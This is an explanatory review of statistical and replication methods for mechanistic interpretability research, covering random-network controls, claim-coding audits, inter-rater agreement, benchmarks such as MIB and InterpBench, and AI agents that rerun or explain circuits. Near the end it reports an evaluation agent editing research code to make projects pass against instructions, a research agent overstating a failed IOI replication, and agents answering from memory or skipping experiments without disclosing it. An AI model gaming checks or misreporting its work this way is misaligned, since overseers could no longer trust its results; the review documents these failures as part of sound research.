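In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis, which found "active" brain regions. They had tested thousands of locations without correcting for the number of tests. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem and propose a random network as the salmon. A researcher applies the same method to the real model and to $B$ randomized copies, then calculates

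$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the real model and $T_b$ the score on copy $b$. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

They tried this on probes, using 100 randomized copies. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the randomized copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. A third probe predicted the locations of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, but this result still passed the test, because the last layers of the trained model did clearly better than randomized layers on top of the same embeddings.

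The test takes little compute for probes but much more for SAEs, because each randomized copy needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train each of their SAEs on one high-end graphics processor, so twenty copies would take about ten days on that hardware.

Comparison with a random network also cannot show whether a finding is the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues give a small example in which two parts, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Switching off either part alone changes nothing, so a circuit with only A, only B or both is perfectly faithful. Forcing either part to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that both belong in the circuit. A paper that reports only the circuit with A has selected one of three faithful circuits, even if the researchers never saw the other two.

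The paper recommends standard effect sizes and shared data to make meta-analysis possible. A reviewer could define the effect size as the real model's score minus the average score of its randomized copies. This would remove the part of the score that a network can get without having learned anything, and the spread among the copies' scores would show how large a difference can arise by chance.

### Selective reporting or better tests

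Selective reporting means that researchers had less favourable results at the time and left them out. The shift from positive to negative results does not by itself show that early researchers did this. SAEBench and AxBench did not exist in 2023, and harder tests will make a field's results look worse even if researchers report everything.

| Possible problem | What researchers have measured | What is only suspected |
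|---|---|---|
| Null results missing from papers | Google DeepMind put some in forum posts because they did not suit a paper | How many never appear anywhere |
| Favourable tasks, prompts or seeds | Results can change greatly with each of these | Whether researchers pick the favourable ones |
| No null control | Random networks and near-random features score well on several metrics | What share of papers leave the control out |
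| Weak baselines | Simple methods often match or beat SAEs | What share of positive papers depend on a weak baseline |

The first row has the most direct evidence. Smith and colleagues explain that they did not consider their findings "a good fit for turning into a paper". An earlier update from Google DeepMind also included negative results and replications that had not met the team's standard for a paper. Both reports are public, but a reviewer who searched only journals and conferences would miss them. Seven of the 2025 post's eight authors had helped to build Gemma Scope, so the team was reporting results that counted against its own work.

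The choice of tasks can change a conclusion even when the researchers are the same. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, the researchers call their results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier. In a case from the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, researchers working with sentiment circuits in Gemma-2-2B improved a standard accuracy measure by 37.19 points with one prompt template and by 2.96 with another, changing nothing else. A paper that used only the first template would make the method look like a major advance.

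The choice of baseline can have a similar effect. One team found that SAE-based classifiers beat a baseline that used only the model's activations on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let their own baseline use information from the whole text, much of the SAEs' apparent advantage disappeared. According to the survey, the two studies also differ in other ways, so the baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

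Weak tests explain the change in SAE results better than unreported failures do. Researchers have shown that several metrics give high scores to random or nearly random features and that stronger baselines reduce the advantage of SAEs, but they don't know how many unfavourable results went unreported. Selective reporting could now favour negative results, because a paper showing that a popular method fails is easier to publish than one showing that it works slightly better than expected. Measuring either kind of bias would require a list of studies registered before their results were known.

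## Two audits that coded the claims of published papers

A reviewer with a complete list of studies would still have to turn each paper into data, such as which model the researchers studied, what they switched off and what they concluded. If two people would code the same paper differently, the pooled result depends on who coded the papers. Nobody appears to have measured whether different readers record the same numbers from circuit papers. The closest work is two audits that coded the wording and justification of claims in interpretability papers.

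### Grading the method and the wording

The larger audit is a pilot study in Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Its codebook assigns both methods and wording to rungs on computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which sorts causal questions into three rungs.

| Rung | Question | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
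| 1. Association | Does A go with B? | Probes, SAE feature descriptions, attention maps | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
| 2. Intervention | Does changing A change B? | Activation patching, ablation, steering | "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3. Counterfactual | On this input, would changing A have changed B? | Causal scrubbing, tests of necessity or uniqueness | "encodes", "performs", "the circuit" |

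Each claim's gap score is the rung of its wording minus the rung of its method, or zero if the difference is negative.

Suppose a paper trains a probe to detect whether a subject is singular or plural and reports that the model "encodes" subject-verb agreement. The probe is on rung 1 and "encodes" is on rung 3, so the gap is 2. Suppose another paper ablates some attention heads, sees accuracy fall and reports that these heads "perform" the IOI task. Ablation is on rung 2 and "perform" is on rung 3, so the gap is 1. If the paper had said only that ablating the heads degrades performance, the gap would be 0. Hedging doesn't change the score, because the codebook treats "may encode" like "encodes".

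The paper does not apply this scale consistently. Its codebook puts "encodes" on rung 3, but its checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. Under the checklist's reading, the probe in the first example would have no gap. The codebook also puts "the circuit" on rung 3 because the phrase implies that the circuit is unique, but elsewhere the paper says that a missing proof of uniqueness is a separate problem from claiming too high a rung.

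### How often the wording exceeded the method

Joshi and colleagues used the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to extract and code 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026. They excluded one claim from the scores because it rested on conceptual analysis. Of the other 185 claims, 46.5% had no gap, 41.1% had a gap of one rung and 12.4% had a gap of two.

In 53.5% of claims, the wording was stronger than the method supported (95% interval: 44% to 63%). The interval comes from resampling whole papers, since claims from the same paper are not independent. In circuit-discovery papers, the average rate was 64%. Abstracts had almost the same rate as the rest of the text (53.3% and 52.9%), so a shortage of space doesn't explain the strong wording. In 12 claims, the gap depended only on a definite article or a conventional verb. Counting those as having no gap lowers the overall rate to 47.0%.

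Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. The score reflects how a reader might interpret a sentence, and many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can recover the information. One of their worked examples, a paper that claims to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, scores as overstated even though several groups have replicated its findings. A reviewer who gave less weight to papers with large gaps would be penalizing them for their wording.

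In a similar audit with human coders, *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles* (Haber, Smith and colleagues, 2018) examined the 50 health studies shared most on social media in 2015. Two reviewers assessed each study independently, and a third settled the final answer. The reviewers judged the language too strong in 34% of the studies. They considered each study's particular weaknesses, such as confounding, instead of assigning a rung to its method, so this figure isn't comparable with 53.5%.

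### Kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa, which Mahale used to compare circuits, also measures agreement between coders:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of items on which the coders agree and $P_e$ is the share expected if each coder assigned codes at random, in the proportions that coder actually used. Suppose two coders each answer "no" for 90 of 100 papers. By chance they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. If they actually agree on 86%, kappa is 0.04/0.18, or only 0.22.

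Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of coders, and for ordered categories it can count a difference of two rungs as worse than a difference of one. Both statistics are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. *Risk of bias and reporting completeness of randomised controlled trials* lists the usual labels for kappa, which are "fair" from 0.21 to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60 and "substantial" up to 0.80.

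### Seven models with the same codebook

To test the codebook, Joshi and colleagues gave the same 186 claims to seven language models from six developers. Before seeing the results, they set an alpha of 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement.

| Code | Alpha | 95% interval | Claims on which all seven agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rung of the method | 0.66 | 0.53–0.77 | 69.9% |
| Rung of the wording | 0.56 | 0.48–0.62 | 34.4% |
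| Size of the gap | 0.56 | 0.50–0.61 | 41.4% |
| Coder's confidence | 0.11 | 0.06–0.16 | 5.9% |

The coding of the wording fell below the threshold that the coding of the method passed. This affects the headline rate, which ranged from 34.4% with DeepSeek V3 as the coder to 65.6% with Mistral Large. The seven rates have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, while the published interval of 44% to 63% implies a standard error of about 5. The choice of coder therefore adds more uncertainty than the choice of papers, but the interval includes only the uncertainty from the choice of papers.

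Claude Opus 4.5 produced the 53.5% figure in an interactive session with human oversight and repeated refinement, but the same model produced 41.9% when given a single fixed prompt for each claim.

Agreement between models may also overstate how well they would agree with people. *OpenExtract* (2026) compared two researchers with three language models on ten papers. The researchers agreed much more with each other than with the models, and the models agreed more with each other than with the researchers.

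Joshi and colleagues also checked 43 claims from 12 of the papers against the originals, and 84% needed no correction. Most errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared. In two cases, the model had overlooked an intervention and recorded the method as purely observational. The appendix describes the human contribution as "setting up" this check, so it is unclear how much of the checking a person did. None of the corrections it describes involved the rung assigned to a claim's wording, the code the models disagreed about most. The check is good evidence that the model copied facts accurately, but not that a person would grade the wording the same way.

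### What the audit recorded about replication

The codebook scores replication as 0 for a finding that others have replicated, 0.5 for partial replication, 1 for a failed attempt and "NA" if the search found no attempt. The search covered Google Scholar citations, GitHub issues, Alignment Forum posts and authors' retrospectives.

The paper reports no totals for this field, and the researchers disabled the part of their analysis script that tests whether replication is related to the gap score. The only results are remarks on the worked examples. One remark counts a paper on SAE evaluation as replicated because it is "consistent with independent SAE evaluations". That is a looser standard than repeating the same experiment, and another coder might have entered "NA".

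A search like this can also miss attempts that nobody wrote up, so "NA" does not mean that nobody tried. Lan and colleagues' proposed reviewing platform would make this field easier to fill in. They also want a system that tracks which arguments each claim depends on, so that readers could see what else is in doubt when a replication fails.

### Stated assumptions in ten papers, then 30

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked more specifically for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for evidence to support a causal claim. For example, a researcher who patches an attention head and concludes that it normally carries out a task assumes that the patch did not activate another route that is usually idle. They argue that researchers should list these assumptions in a numbered section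 of their papers, as economists commonly do, and explain how the conclusions would change if one failed.

Lin and Liu first chose ten well-known papers, which one person coded. None had a dedicated section on assumptions. Six discussed their assumptions partially, and four did not state any. Lin and Liu judged that none had a test capable of refuting its causal claim, though three had a partial one. Five offered a good score, such as high faithfulness, as causal support without saying what else would have to be true. Three others offered a good score as causal support but added caveats.

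Two human coders then worked independently through 30 papers.

| What the coders recorded | Same code | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of causal claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Whether the paper states its assumptions | 57% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Whether a test could refute the claim | 77% | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Whether a score stands in for assumptions | 77% | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The last two rows have the same raw agreement but different kappas because the coders' answers to the final question were more lopsided, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about 60% of papers, compared with 52% in the row above. In the second row, alpha is well below kappa, which usually means that the coders used the categories at different rates. Lin and Liu report that the coders disagreed about whether informal remarks on limitations count as partial disclosure.

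Neither coder found a section dedicated to assumptions in any of the 30 papers, and Lin and Liu treat this as their most robust result. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. An abstract cannot show whether the main text has such a section, so finding none in 30 papers adds almost nothing to finding none in ten. If the ten had been a random sample, the 95% upper limit on the share of papers with such a section would be about 26%. But Lin and Liu chose the ten deliberately and say that the audit does not estimate how common the practice is.

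The other counts depend heavily on the coding rules. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers use a score in place of assumptions, depending on how coding disagreements are settled. In a further round of coding for stated assumptions, the new coder's agreement with one earlier coder on 20 papers had a kappa of 0.49, but agreement with the settled codes for all 30 had a kappa of only 0.08.

Lin and Liu see the low agreement between coders as support for their proposal. They reason that coders could easily agree on assumptions if papers stated them clearly. That is plausible, but vague coding rules would also lower agreement. In medicine, *Effect of standardized training on the reliability* suggests that its agreement may have been higher than in earlier studies because it used specific decision rules and trained raters. Coding the full texts under tighter rules would help separate the two explanations.

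### Ten heads or 26

Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues "patched 10 attention heads" in the IOI study, which the original paper does not support. Wang and colleagues patched every head in the model in turn to find those that affect the output, and the resulting circuit has 26 heads. Lin and Liu also say that an early SAE study attributed behaviour to features in GPT-2, but *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer.

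Neither mistake affects the audit's counts, but in a meta-analysis the number of heads and the name of the model would be data. A second person extracting them independently would probably have written "26" and "one-layer transformer", and both people would have rechecked the papers to resolve the mismatch. They would also need to record which version they read, because an earlier workshop abstract by Wang and colleagues reports 28 heads in the circuit.

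A second reader might also have questioned some of the judgements. Lin and Liu code the IOI paper as having no test that could refute its claim, and say that it never addressed parallel pathways. But Wang and colleagues introduce their completeness test with an example of two identical circuits running in parallel, where finding only one would give perfect faithfulness. Their circuit failed the hardest version of that test. One could argue that this tests a criterion rather than a stated assumption, but it is hard to defend coding the paper as having no test.

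For medical reviews, Cochrane requires at least two people to extract outcome data independently and to define in advance how they will resolve disagreements. It calls duplicate extraction of other study characteristics "highly desirable". These rules exist because mistakes are common. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) reports error rates of up to 50% in the studies it reviewed.

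Double-checking does not remove every error. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* reports a trial in which double-checking lowered the error rate from 65% to 45% for studies of drugs and from 60% to 40% for studies of other treatments.

### Which fields a reviewer can extract now

Raters agree more on what researchers did than on how well they did it. In *Applying the Risk of Bias Tool in a Systematic Review*, kappa was 0.86 for how a trial generated its random sequence but 0.40 for selective reporting. Agreement can also be much lower between teams than within one. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared different teams' ratings of 109 physical-therapy trials and found a kappa of 0.62 for the random sequence and 0.02 for the overall risk of bias.

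The accuracy of AI extraction also varies with the type of question. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) compared GPT-5.0 with human extraction on 536 papers. The model matched the human answer 85% of the time for free-text fields and 84% for single-choice fields, but only 66% when several options could apply. People can find such questions difficult too. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), agreement among the experts on multiple-choice questions had an alpha of 0.34.

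For circuit papers, the two audits suggest the following.

| Field | Evidence | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of method | Alpha of 0.66 between models; two errors in 43 checked claims | Yes |
| Model studied and size of circuit | Usually stated, but Lin and Liu made an error in each | Yes, with two extractors |
| Dedicated section on assumptions | No coder found one | Yes, from the full text |
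| Strength of the wording | Alpha of 0.56; gap rates from 34% to 66% | Only with several coders, reporting the range |
| Partial discussion of assumptions | Kappa from 0.08 to 0.49 | No, until papers list their assumptions |
| Replication status | No totals and no measure of agreement | No, until someone keeps a record of attempts |

Neither audit coded the ablation scheme, the output measure or the faithfulness formula, all of which a reviewer needs before comparing two scores. These are facts about what the researchers did, so when a paper states them, agreement between extractors should be closer to the level found for random sequences than to the level found for risk of bias. A short pilot with two extractors would test this.

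The model's name may be the field that most needs better reporting, even though it looks like the easiest. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026) used language models to extract details from papers on text generation, and the names of the models studied were among the fields where the extracted answers matched human answers least well. In circuit papers, the name can also be ambiguous, as Xu's "GPT-2 124M" was, and a second extractor would not resolve the ambiguity.

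## Re-running published circuits with shared benchmarks and AI agents

The main alternative to pooling published scores is to rerun every circuit under one protocol and pool the new scores, which can avoid many of the problems with extracting scores from papers.

### Patient records and model weights

The closest equivalent in medicine is a meta-analysis of individual patient data. The reviewers ask each trial's investigators for the record of every patient, apply the same definitions and statistical model to all the records, and combine the trials. This removes differences that arose only because the original teams analysed their data differently. But the reviewers cannot measure anything a trial did not record, or find out how the same patients would have fared on another dose.

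| | Pooling published results | Individual patient data | Rerunning circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer needs | The papers | Every patient's record | Model weights, prompts and a list of the circuit's components |
| What the reviewer can standardize | The scale of the effect size | Definitions, subgroups and statistical model | All of these, plus the intervention and the outcome measure |
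| What the reviewer still lacks | Anything the papers leave out | Anything the trials did not measure | Anything nobody has released |

Rerun results would still need a random-effects model, because circuits in ten models would get different scores even under identical conditions. Tau would still describe the spread, but that spread would come from the models and their circuits, whereas the spread of published scores also reflects differences in method. Miller and colleagues took this approach on a small scale when they rescored the IOI circuit.

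### The same tests on six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six published circuits through one set of statistical tests. Two of the circuits come from programs that a compiler had turned into transformer weights, so the right answer was known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. The IOI and greater-than circuits are in GPT-2 small, and the induction and docstring circuits are in much smaller transformers. (The docstring task is the program-documentation task mentioned earlier.)

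Three of the tests are strict. The equivalence test compares the circuit's score with the full model's on each prompt. If the circuit is as good as the model, each should score higher about half the time:

$$\left|\,P\big(s(C) > s(M)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right| < 0.1$$

Here $s(C)$ and $s(M)$ are the scores of the circuit and the model on a random prompt. The circuit fails if there is convincing evidence that its win rate is outside 40% to 60%.

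The independence test removes the circuit and scores the rest of the model. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the score of the rest of the model on a prompt should be statistically independent of the full model's score on that prompt.

The minimality test checks a circuit for unnecessary connections. To measure the effect of removing an unnecessary connection, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of the new connections. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. The circuit fails if removing at least one of its own connections has an effect that is not noticeably different from the effects of these removals.

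Two more flexible tests compare the circuit with 100 random ones. The circuit passes the sufficiency test if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. It passes the partial necessity test if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit.

| Test | Compiled circuits | Induction | Docstring | IOI | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Both pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
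| Independence | Both pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Both pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| More faithful than random circuits with this share of the model's connections | – | 30% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Worse to remove than a random circuit from the rest of the model | – | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Worse to remove than a random circuit from the whole model | – | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

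The four circuits from trained models are clearly better than random selections, but none passes all three strict tests. The two from GPT-2 small fail all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections and about 20% of the IOI circuit's without making either much less faithful.

Counting passes alone can mislead a reviewer. In the equivalence and independence tests, a circuit passes when there is too little evidence against it, so testing on fewer prompts makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss a real fault. The equivalence test also ignores the size of each difference. A circuit that scores very slightly below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the rest passes.

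For a meta-analysis, the win rate behind the equivalence test would be more useful than the test's pass-or-fail result. The win rate runs from 0 to 1 in every model, has an ordinary standard error and does not depend on the units of the score. A reviewer would also need to report the size of the differences.

One result supports an earlier warning about ablation schemes. With resampling ablation, removing only the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, but this did not happen with zero ablation.

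Rerunning a circuit also avoids some copying errors. Shi and colleagues cite the faithfulness of Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit as 0.2, although the averages of 3.56 and 3.10 logits differ by 0.46. The 0.2 may come from another version of the paper, but someone who reruns the circuit can measure its faithfulness without relying on either figure.

### A shared benchmark for discovery methods

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests methods for finding circuits. It fixes the prompts, the corrupted counterpart of each prompt and the scoring formula. Researchers develop a method on public data and submit its circuits to an online leaderboard, which scores them on a private test set. For IOI, the private set uses names and objects that do not appear in the public test or training data, so a circuit cannot score well just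 because it fits the prompts used to find it.

The benchmark covers four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC collection. The table shows how often four public language models gave the right answer.

| Model | IOI | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | ARC, easy | ARC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
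| Llama-3.1 8B | 69% | 92% | 95% | 89% | 93% | 79% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 82% | 100% | 74% | 62% | 79% | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 30% | 33% | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 6% | 0% | 9% | 3% | 3% |

Llama's low score on IOI probably comes from free generation, like the low GPT-2 scores discussed earlier. GPT-2 small can do only IOI, so a reviewer could compare circuits in all four models only on that task. Four models are too few for a useful prediction interval unless their scores are very similar.

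Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used faithfulness for two different purposes. Some want the parts of a model that help it do a task, and others want every part that affects the task, including those that make it worse. The benchmark has a measure for each. Both use the baseline-subtracting formula for faithfulness, $f$, and apply it to circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them:

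$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

$C_k$ is the circuit a method finds when limited to a share $k$ of the connections. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. A circuit that omits the negative name movers can have a faithfulness above 1, which raises its CPR but worsens its CMD.

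Averaging over sizes avoids the need to choose a cut-off. However, these formulas give 90% of the weight to circuits with more than a tenth of the model's connections, and published circuits are usually much smaller. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below 10% of the connections and everything from 10% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.07, close to the ideal of zero, even though its small circuits would be useless.

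Attribution methods, which include EAP-IG, and methods that learn which connections to keep performed best. A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can locate a variable, such as the digit carried in an addition, inside a model. Distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn where a variable is stored, did best on this part. SAE features did no better than plain neurons, which is consistent with the negative SAE results since 2025.

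For a meta-analysis, the benchmark is useful mainly for its fixed prompts and formulas. The CPR and CMD scores evaluate a discovery method and do not test a particular claim, such as that 26 named heads carry out IOI.

### Models with known circuits

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the mechanism the model uses. This is hard to check in GPT-2 small because nobody has a complete account of its mechanisms. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, gets around the problem with 86 small transformers whose circuits are known in advance. According to Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, its developers built most of them as follows:

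1. Write a short program, for example to sort or count symbols, in a language designed to match the operations of a transformer.
2. Compile the program into a transformer, so that each component has a known job. The resulting weights look nothing like those of a trained model.
3. Train a second transformer to use the same circuit, and penalize it whenever components outside the circuit affect the output. Its weights look much more natural.

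MIB includes a model of this type for IOI. Because the model's true connections are known, the benchmark can measure how often a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested the faithfulness measure itself, using ten InterpBench models and four tasks in ordinary language models. They compared pairs of same-sized circuits in the same model, checking whether the circuit with higher faithfulness also better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. If it did worse, they called the pair misranked.

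Faithfulness here is how closely the circuit's probabilities for all possible outputs match the model's. The table shows the share of misranked pairs among circuits that four discovery methods found in the ordinary language models.

| Discovery method | Faithfulness under resampling | Under mean ablation | Under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
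| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP (learns which connections to keep) | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

A circuit cannot run unless something replaces the parts of the model it leaves out. The resampling column is the fairest test because Geng and colleagues also used resampling for those replacements when they measured the circuit's answers. The other two columns partly reflect differences between ablation schemes, which earlier studies had already found.

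Even in the first column, most of the mistakes are small. On average, the better-scoring circuit matched the model's answers 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points less often than the other circuit, depending on the method. Each circuit was tested on only 100 new prompts, so one point is one prompt, and it is often uncertain which circuit is better. Geng and colleagues also tried two other faithfulness scores. In 144 of 15,948 comparisons (0.9%), the circuit that did better on all three scores was at least five points worse at matching the model's answers.

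Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replacement values, which give the circuit inputs it would never receive in the intact model. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original values outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and the correction held on new prompts. The search could try up to 50 sets of values for each pair, so some corrections may be due to luck, but the result is still good evidence that the replacement values contribute to misranking.

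The InterpBench models provide more direct evidence that a good score does not identify the mechanism. In one of them, the known circuit matched the model's answers 97.8% of the time. EAP-IG found 30 different circuits of the same size that averaged 100%, so all or almost all of them must contain different connections from the known circuit.

The study also reran four published circuits from ordinary language models. The greater-than circuit was right on 99.7% of new prompts. The IOI circuit gave the model's answer on 99.0%, a circuit for predicting acronyms on 87.7% and the docstring circuit on only 34.0%. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the docstring circuit had a faithfulness of 0.765 with resampling. The two docstring results are compatible, because faithfulness compares average logit differences while the 34.0% is based on individual answers, but they give very different impressions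 of the circuit. A review that reran every circuit would therefore need to choose its outcome measure as carefully as its ablation scheme.

### An agent that reruns research code

*zroe1's Shortform*, a forum post about AI safety papers, estimates that a junior researcher can find out how solid a paper's results are in 10 to 25 hours. At that rate, checking 100 papers by hand would take 1,000 to 2,500 hours, or roughly six months to more than a year of full-time work.

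Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tried to automate much of this work with MechEvalAgent, a system built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It runs the research code as well, unlike the language models that coded claims from the text of papers. It uses a checklist to assess whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, whether a fresh run gives the same results and whether the findings extend to new data or models.

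Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects, 10 by human researchers and 20 by an AI research agent. Half of the agent's projects were attempts to replicate established findings. A human expert checked each project using the same checklist. MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 problems they had identified, plus 51 they had missed. When it could not run the code, agreement fell to about 45%.

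The human experts needed 2.2 hours per project on average, and often more than 3.35 hours for human-written code. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for the AI-written projects and about an hour for the human-written ones. At an hour each, 100 human-written projects would take about four days of computer time.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. The checklist also penalizes repetitive code, and a project passed a check only if it passed in all three of MechEvalAgent's runs, so a failure does not necessarily mean the finding was wrong. But some failures were serious. In one replication of the IOI circuit, the research agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its own output showed that the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it scored the wrong name slightly higher on average. A reviewer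 who recorded only conclusions would have counted this as a successful replication.

Bai and colleagues suspect that the research agent relied on memorized information about the published result. MechEvalAgent detected the contradiction, and the human expert also judged that the conclusion was not sufficiently justified.

In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the research code to make a project pass, despite instructions not to. Stricter prompts and file restrictions largely stopped this. A reviewer who uses such an agent should keep the original files where the agent cannot change them and save a log of every run.

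### Remembered answers and doubtful references

Explaining what each component of a circuit does requires judgement, unlike rerunning a circuit test, which only requires working code. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent to explain components and compared its explanations with published ones. The six tasks included IOI in two models, greater-than and acronyms. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components. For each component, it proposed explanations, tested them with experiments and revised them.

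Its explanations agreed with the published ones fairly well, though seldom perfectly. A simpler system, which gave the same language model a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one step, did about as well.

Haklay and colleagues then found reasons to distrust this comparison. When they asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads by number and described their roles. It remembered the circuit well but not perfectly, naming five duplicate-token heads when the original circuit has three. During the experiments, Claude never mentioned that it recognized the task. For some other tasks, it could guess a plausible mechanism from the prompts alone.

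To test how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy on IOI changed little until scrambled data made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. This drop shows that memory cannot explain all of the agent's success. The stable accuracy at lower noise levels could mean that the agent remembered the answer or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

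The published explanations were not always reliable either. Tigges and colleagues had described head 6 of layer 2 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but in 150 samples of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that rejected the label would lose points, although it might be right.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swapped every pair of heads in a circuit and checked whether heads that researchers or agents had grouped together were more interchangeable than heads from different groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published IOI groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. The published groups for a task about coloured objects scored only 0.02. The test could help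 a reviewer check whether several heads share a role, but it cannot show whether the role is described correctly.

### Agents on unfamiliar circuits

Khan and colleagues reduced the risk of memorization by using 84 InterpBench circuits and leaving out the two IOI models. Their agent had to assign each of 163 components to one of five general roles, describe what the component does and infer the circuit's task. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the four models tried in the agent, also graded the descriptions from 0 to 1. Each description received the lower of the two grades, and these agreed well with human judges' grades on a sample.

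| Model behind the agent | Right role | Quality of descriptions | Right task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Always guessing the most common role would be right 44% of the time. The three stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses, but their experiments often tested only part of a hypothesis or crashed. Newer models write more reliable code, so crashes are probably less of a problem now.

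Incomplete testing is more worrying, because it may not affect the score. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code without prescribing a procedure. It identified the task as often as their own agent did, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four others, it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. A correct answer from such an agent would not show that it had rerun the experiment.

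The researchers also tested the models on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the ten components correctly and GPT-5.4 explained six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, explained only one. Gemini often treated a component as important because the component's activity matched the answer, even when switching that component off made little difference. One circuit is not enough to rank the models, but the results show that good performance on the benchmark's small circuits, which average two components, doesn't guarantee good performance on larger ones.

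### Replications by Second Look

People have also begun to replicate interpretability papers systematically. Roe argued in *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* that nobody was systematically checking empirical AI safety papers, and proposed a team to do it. The University of Chicago's XLab then ran the Second Look Fellowship, whose fellows, according to Roe, replicate papers that other safety research depends on.

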